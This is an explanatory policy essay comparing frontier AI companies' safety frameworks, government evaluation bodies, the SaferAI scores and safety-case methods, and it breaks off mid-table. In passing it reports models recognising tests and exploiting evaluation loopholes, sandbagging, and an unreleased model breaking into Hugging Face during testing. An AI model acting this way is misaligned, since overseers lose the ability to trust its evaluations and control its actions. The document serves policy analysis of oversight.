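# Whether government research and evaluation can strengthen the voluntary safety policies of frontier AI companies

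## What company safety policies are and which public bodies test AI models

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable models of the day. These risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The policies began as voluntary promises, though the European Union and California now attach some legal duties to them. Each company still writes its own policy, decides whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, and revises it when it sees fit.

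Governments have built their own capacity to test AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, work by agreement with the companies, while the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. How much each body can strengthen a company's safety policy depends on the body's legal powers and on how the policy works.

### How a policy works

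In most policies, the company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and states in advance what it will do if the ability appears. For example, if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have stated safeguards in place before release. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold. METR, the research group that first proposed this approach, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

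To apply the rule, a company first works out the steps a person with little training might take to obtain a weapon, and which of those steps a model could help with. It then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. For biological weapons, testers may ask the model long questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

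A model's test result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it use more computing power or train it further on the task. A low score shows little unless the testers tried hard, because the model may pass a more thorough test. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared dealt with elicitation.

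If the tests show that the model has reached the threshold, the company must apply safeguards, which are measures to keep people from using the model's dangerous abilities. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for suspicious behaviour, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft. Companies combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers with ten attempts could get past a model's defences about half the time. A company therefore has to test its safeguards as well as its model's abilities.

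The same update reports that three companies applied the rule in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their internal tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. None of the three had shown that its model was dangerous, so the decision depended on how good the tests were and how cautious the company chose to be when the results were inconclusive.

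Beyond test results, some companies and governments want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the argument is set out in steps, readers who doubt the conclusion can see which step to challenge. For a model with biological knowledge, a company might argue that the model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, that filters stop most of the rest, that skilled attackers needed weeks to defeat both, and that account monitoring would find an attacker sooner.

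### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to governments that each company will publish a safety policy. Four more companies joined later. Under the central clause, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company chooses its own thresholds.

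Two smaller developers, Magic and Naver, published policies in mid-2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI followed in February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris, bringing the total to twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the documents change over time, still covered twelve in September 2026. The texts have changed a good deal, and Anthropic alone had issued nine versions by July 2026.

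The twelve companies with published policies are well short of the number that promised one. METR's early 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories with no policy, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). More than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Z.ai or its Chinese rivals DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The published policies also differ widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them between 8% and 34% against standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

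### What the public bodies may do

The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. AISI can ask a company for access to a model, test what it receives, do its own research and publish. It cannot block a release or require a company to hand over a model.

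CAISI has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change in terminology. CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation.

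CAISI's powers are much like AISI's. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI needs no agreement to assess open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026, CAISI could assess it and publish the result without asking. Consent matters for models that a company keeps on its own servers, especially those it has not yet released.

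An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary American route. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* found no penalty for a developer that opts out and no authority to delay a release, but noted that the government is also a large customer, so developers may feel some pressure to take part.

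Other parts of the American government can compel AI companies to act. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This power to restrict who may use a model is different from a power to demand one for testing. An industry executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* saw no obvious basis in existing national-security law for compelling companies to submit models.

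Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can itself compel a developer. It opened in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It is a regulator that also does some of the work of a testing institute, and it includes a unit for AI safety. Since August 2025, the Act has required documentation and cooperation from developers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Office, as part of the European Commission, demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the company that provides it. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must also send the Office each update of their safety framework, within five business days according to Zhu.

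### Four ways a policy can be stronger

A policy becomes stronger if its commitments are more precise, if its tests are more accurate, if outsiders can check compliance, or if the company would face greater consequences for abandoning it. A policy can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

Precision is the easiest quality to judge from a policy's text. The Emirati company G42 set its biological threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which is so broad that a search engine might arguably meet it. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. "Meaningful" is still open to argument, but two testers would at least be making the same comparison. Revisions can reduce precision. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the historical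 rate as an example in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but Zhu found that a later version had dropped the figure.

A precise threshold can still rest on a poor test. In December 2025 xAI made release conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models state what they believe. Anyone with access to the model could check that rate, but it may not indicate how the model would behave in serious use. In June 2026 xAI replaced the threshold with a qualitative criterion. Accurate testing has also become harder in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

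To check compliance, someone outside the company must be able to see what it tested, what it found and what it did next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that many thresholds cannot be compared or audited, which lets a company defend a fast release while claiming to be as careful as its competitors. The Future of Life Institute complained in July 2026 that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

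The last property is how serious the consequences are for a company that abandons its commitments. The same index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A law, a contract or a likely loss of customers can make the consequences of such a change more serious. A better test adds little to them, because the company that receives the result can usually still move the threshold.

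### Why companies seek government help and why they resist it

Governments know things about weapons that companies do not. A biologist at an AI company may recognise a correct answer about a pathogen but not know whether it would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, because part of that knowledge is secret. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments and that specialists from across government may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

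Public testing can also give companies credibility. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so a good result from a public laboratory should carry more weight with customers and legislators. Companies also worry that their safeguards will do less good if attackers can use a competitor's unprotected model, while the careful developer still pays for them. A common standard would ease both problems. This may be partly why OpenAI asked for binding national rules and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models in a June 2026 strategy paper, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported.

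The most immediate objection to government access is delay. A draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30. Competitors release new models within weeks of each other, so even a 30-day wait puts a company at a disadvantage. Leaks are another worry, because an unreleased model is among the most valuable things a company owns. The order therefore makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

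A company that lets the government examine its model also gives up some control over the verdict. The export-control case shows how much control a company can lose, although it did not arise from a voluntary test. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

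## What the published policies promise and what they leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with biological weapons, which makes biology a good basis for comparing their policies. Comparing them on cyberattacks would be harder because Anthropic's current table of thresholds doesn't include them. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a much thinner policy that still keeps its promise to publish one.

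Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later the company was still applying it to a new model. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as excerpted in METR's December 2025 survey, which also covered Cohere.

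### How the companies word the threshold

| Company | Whom the model would help | What help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
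| Google DeepMind, in METR | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

Cohere has no row because METR found no capability threshold in its policy.

The same test result could count differently under each of the three thresholds, although they look alike. Suppose biology graduates try to complete the steps of producing a known pathogen, some with a model's help and others with only the tools of 2021. If the group with the model does better, OpenAI has to decide whether the difference is "meaningful". Anthropic has to decide whether it is significant, and also whether the graduates could go on to use the weapon and cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's wording calls for an estimate of expected harm, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. A laboratory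 trial cannot measure that chance, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many the police would stop.

The baseline affects the result too. If the comparison group could use today's freely downloadable models, it would do better, and the model under test would seem to add less. OpenAI's fixed baseline date keeps its threshold from rising as publicly available models improve.

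Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, higher biological threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's, called "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. A model reaches Anthropic's if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic also specifies a baseline for this threshold, the best AI models of 2023. This wording is more precise than the company's wording for novices, but it would be much harder to test.

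The same policy can contain both vague and precise wording. G42's policy sets a very broad biological threshold, but METR also quotes a narrower description from it, of a person with only introductory biology experience developing a weapon.

### Which test decides

No test score alone determines whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI's staff develop or adopt evaluations that indicate when a model may have reached one. If a model might be sandbagging (doing worse on a test than it would in real use), they must either work around this or assume a cautious upper limit for its ability.

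Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, reasoning that they might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, since a test that is hard one year may be easy the next. But a company that chooses its test after building the model can choose a convenient one, and outsiders have no earlier promise to compare it with.

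Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months in place of fixed tests. Each report will include its evaluation results and its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues part of its case through numbered claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) is low. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Readers can dispute a particular claim in such a report more easily than a bare statement that a model passed.

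### What safeguards follow, and who decides

Once a model can help novices, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it already has. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), restricted exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security controls. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones of this type that Anthropic used, so outside testers have a definite baseline to measure against.

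Anthropic sets out its own plan alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For the higher biological threshold, it thinks developers would probably need security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Its own plan for that threshold is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so outsiders can hold it only to its own plan.

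OpenAI makes firmer promises on paper in its Preparedness Framework. At the lower threshold, "High", it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model externally. At the higher threshold, "Critical", it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework guarantees no risk-reducing practice.

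OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026, for cybersecurity rather than biology. The company paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The framework did slow the company down, but the rule in its table allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified the missing safeguards, and it does not require anyone outside the company to agree that they are adequate.

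The rule also works only if the company correctly judges what the model can do. Earlier in 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained by saying the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since required new monitoring when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

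At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the group's guidance, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Executives know the models best and can act quickly, but they are also responsible for revenue and release dates.

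### When a company may make an exception

Anthropic's main exception rests on marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If a competitor had released a model that helped novices just as much and had weaker safeguards, Anthropic could argue that its release would make little difference. If it does, it must publish how it compares with competitors and what benefits it expects from going ahead. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

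Anthropic introduced this approach in February 2026, replacing what GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. That could well be true, but each company can say the same about the others, and all of them can then lower their standards together.

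Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if they can all make strong arguments that their models are safe. Both promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk. METR found conditions for halting both release and development in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but some of the surrounding language gives the company considerable discretion, such as a statement that something "may be updated if deemed necessary".

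METR found that Cohere's policy includes no conditions for halting release or development, no schedule for evaluations and no commitment to draw out a model's full ability. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. It explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on their likelihood is methodologically immature. If a government laboratory found that a Cohere model could help a novice make a pathogen, no threshold in the company's own policy would require it to act.

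### What most of the twelve policies share

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies and found three in all of them: safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Every company except Naver also promises to protect model weights against theft. Nine companies say when or how often they will run evaluations.

The policies differ more in what a company will do if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both development and release. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting release, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development. A company that would halt only a release could keep using the model internally, where it might be stolen or help staff build the next model.

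Most policies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Fewer cover mass persuasion, models that copy themselves to other computers, or models that deceive their developers. METR's counts predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they show whether a policy includes an element but not how strong that element is. Anthropic's policy, for example, still has conditions for halting, but they now depend partly on its competitors.

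### How SaferAI scored the policies

To judge strength as well as presence, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible dangers, and risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

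A company scores 0% if its policy does not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording that commits a company ("we will") scores higher than tentative wording ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

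One criterion is whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic's policy described such a role in detail and scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role without describing it fully, and each received 25%. The median score was 0%. The researchers multiplied each score by the criterion's weight and averaged the results within the group. Anthropic scored 49% for governance, and its overall score of 34% is the average of its four group scores.

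| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
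| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The median score was lowest for risk identification, mainly because almost no company describes how it would look for dangers that are not already on its list. Risk analysis was nearly as low, and the researchers call it the weakest area across the industry because ten of the twelve companies scored below 22%. They calculated that a policy matching the highest company score on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis, and 54% overall.

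These scores measure only what the policies say. A company with careful internal practices would score badly if its policy was short, and a detailed policy would score well even if the company ignored it. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, since a company can earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. Rankings depend on what the graders count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's result.

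Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The current version might gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some where firm requirements have become recommendations.

### Whether standards from aviation and nuclear power are fair

A reasonable objection to SaferAI's use of standards from aviation and nuclear power is that those industries developed their methods over decades, largely by studying accidents. An AI company has no comparable record from which to calculate the chance that someone will use its model to start an epidemic, and any figure it published might look more reliable than it was. On this view, a score of 18% mostly shows that the field is young.

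The SaferAI researchers accept part of this. They call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural for a new field. But they think the differences between AI and older industries are reasons to plan more in advance. An AI disaster could be irreversible, abilities can appear suddenly, and a model might hide what it can do, so companies may not get the chance to learn from accidents. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on these policies, and investors and the public may expect them to provide the same assurance they get from other dangerous industries.

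Their better answer is the imaginary policy made from the companies' own best practices, since everything in it has already been written down by some AI company. This answer is most convincing on governance, where the median score was 20% even though naming a responsible executive or involving internal auditors requires no scientific advance. The objection still largely holds for risk analysis, because even the combined best practices score only 39%. More research could help there, including research by governments.

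### The gaps that recur

- Thresholds depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and companies struggle to apply even the more detailed ones. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has revised that threshold twice since then. A government laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice, but the company still decides how much help is too much.

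- Companies rarely say how much risk they would accept. SaferAI would have given credit for a maximum number of deaths, or even for a scenario described in words, but every company scored below 25% on this. OpenAI comes close. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but then promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying what probability would be low enough.

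- Companies keep the important choices for themselves. They choose the tests, judge the results and decide whether a competitor's behaviour justifies an exception. Many policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and SaferAI often could not tell who had the final say or a veto.

- Outsiders check very little. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% even on involving their own internal auditors. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right. It must seek outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI began a broader experiment in November 2026. Under the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,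 four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

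## How government guidance and research change the text of policies

The UK's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was the first government overview of what a frontier safety policy might contain. It appeared on 27 October, a few days before an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Officials had asked leading AI companies to publish their own policies under the paper's nine headings. The government posted seven replies that day, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

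British and American agencies have published more guidance since then, and the companies have rewritten their policies many times. It is hard to show that the guidance led to these changes, because much of the guidance describes what companies were already doing.

### What the British government asked for

One of the nine headings, "responsible capability scaling", covers most of what companies now put in a frontier safety policy. The government listed seven practices under it. A company would assess risks before building or releasing a model, set thresholds for the risk it would accept, and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. It would adapt those safeguards to each stage of a model's use and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It would also share its risk assessments with governments and other companies, and accept both internal accountability and outside verification.

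Some of the details went further than most policies do today. Companies were to base thresholds on tests specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. They could set lower buffer thresholds, so that safeguards would be ready before a model became seriously dangerous. They would tell the government when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing it.

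None of this was binding. The government called its list a "potential menu" and said it was not recommending any particular combination. It had gathered the practices from companies, academics and civil society, and six of the nine headings matched promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023.

Outside researchers soon treated the menu as a standard. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the seven replies against 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Their team of fifteen gave a company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it did not. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

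These scores are much higher than SaferAI's later ones, partly because the British list included practices that AI companies already followed. The 42 practices also counted equally, so Google DeepMind and Microsoft could score 75% without a published policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy, and Microsoft pointed to one that OpenAI had not yet published.

The review was more useful for finding weaknesses in the guidance and in the companies' replies. All six companies met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers thought might mean the government had worded it too vaguely. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

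### Later guidance from AISI and NIST

By early 2025 the Seoul commitments had given more companies a reason to write a safety policy, and researchers at AISI produced an overview to help them. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divided a policy into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. It drew on current thinking from companies, governments and researchers, so a company that followed its advice would partly be adopting its competitors' ideas.

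American guidance on misuse has taken longer. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, released a first draft in July 2024 and a second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The voluntary guidelines cover how to identify, measure and reduce risks to public safety and national security at each stage of a model's life. According to NIST, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and the second added an appendix on how to evaluate models.

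NIST appears never to have finished the guidelines. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* entry lists NIST as still processing them. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, also treats the document as a draft. A company can still use a draft, but it would be odd for an auditor or a customer to hold a company to one.

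CAISI's newest guidance is about AI agents, systems that take actions on their own to reach a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency), lists ten voluntary practices. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. This would include an agent breaking into another company's system to finish a test, but not if an attacker had tricked it into doing so, since the agencies treat the attacker's instructions as the cause.

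The agencies want developers to give agents only the access they need, assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and rehearse their response to an incident. After an incident, they want the developer to keep the evidence, check that it can contain the agent before restarting it, and notify the government. This advice covers training and testing as well as release, which matters because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing.

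### How a safety case works

AISI's most distinctive research on policies concerns safety cases. A safety case covers one system in one use, whereas a frontier safety policy covers all of a company's most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, explains that a safety case can show that a company has followed its policy. The safety case must also justify the policy itself, by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds would be safe enough.

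Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that it believes is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack. It could build its safety case like this:

1. The company makes a precise claim and sets the conditions under which it holds. It might claim that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, provided that customers can use it only through the company's own service. The GovAI paper uses the same figures as an illustration.

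2. It divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. Attackers might use the model to guide a beginner, find unknown flaws in software or run a whole attack. The company claims that this list is complete, that each use requires certain tasks, that the model cannot do those tasks, and that better prompts and tools will not change this within a year.

3. It gives evidence for each smaller claim. A study of past attacks could support the list of uses, and tests on simulated computer networks could show that the model fails at the tasks. A report from outside testers could show that the company tried hard to draw out the model's full ability.

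4. A reviewer looks for the weakest link. The model might fail to break into a network alone but still save a skilled attacker several days of work. In that case the test result would be correct and the main claim could still be false. The company would then need a different test, stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

Researchers call this an inability argument because it depends on the model being unable to do something. It no longer works for the most capable models in cybersecurity. OpenAI has concluded that its Astra model meets the company's highest threshold in that area. A company with such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. These arguments are harder to support, since a safeguard may fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

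British nuclear regulators used safety cases from 1965, and researchers outside government had proposed them for frontier AI before AISI published its own work on them. AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers then wrote templates that a developer could fill in, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and one for arguing that the developer can keep control of a model that might work against it.

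AISI also explained how companies could use safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that one team write the case and another look for faults in it before it reaches the decision-maker. They conclude that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because nobody yet knows how to word the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far to trust tests that a model might deliberately fail.

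### What safety engineers object to

Some specialists in older industries think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on a safety case should begin when engineers start designing a system and continue until they retire it. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and address whether it is safe to release. The paper compares this approach with the one used for aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design process, and for which tests are only one part of the safety argument.

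They also find faults in the arguments themselves. The cyber template from AISI's researchers supports the claim that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that the template omits an argument for why the evidence proves the claim. In the example above, that would mean concluding that the model could not help a real attacker just because it failed tests on a simulated network.

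A developer could reply that engineers understand an engine's parts and can predict how it will behave, while nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its design. The argument that an AI model is safe therefore has to rely more on tests. But companies should still consider safety earlier. A developer can change its training methods to limit what a model knows about biological weapons, and can record why it thought a new design was worth the risk. The British government's 2023 list already included risk assessments before development, on the grounds that someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release.

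Company policies are similarly narrow. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a safety case informs the company's assessment of a model that has reached a critical threshold. For models that people could misuse, the framework requires the company to show before external release that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't require this before internal use or further development.

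A more basic doubt is whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in the GovAI paper that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective in any industry, although most practitioners believe in them. Critics have long warned that a safety case can give false assurance, because it is difficult to write a good one or spot a bad one. A company that has already decided to release a model has a reason to write a persuasive case, so it is important that someone with no stake in the release reviews it.

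### Recommendations before and after

One way to test whether guidance influences company policies is to compare the policies from before and after a recommendation. In the table below, one policy moved towards what public researchers recommended and two moved away from it.

| Recommendation | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
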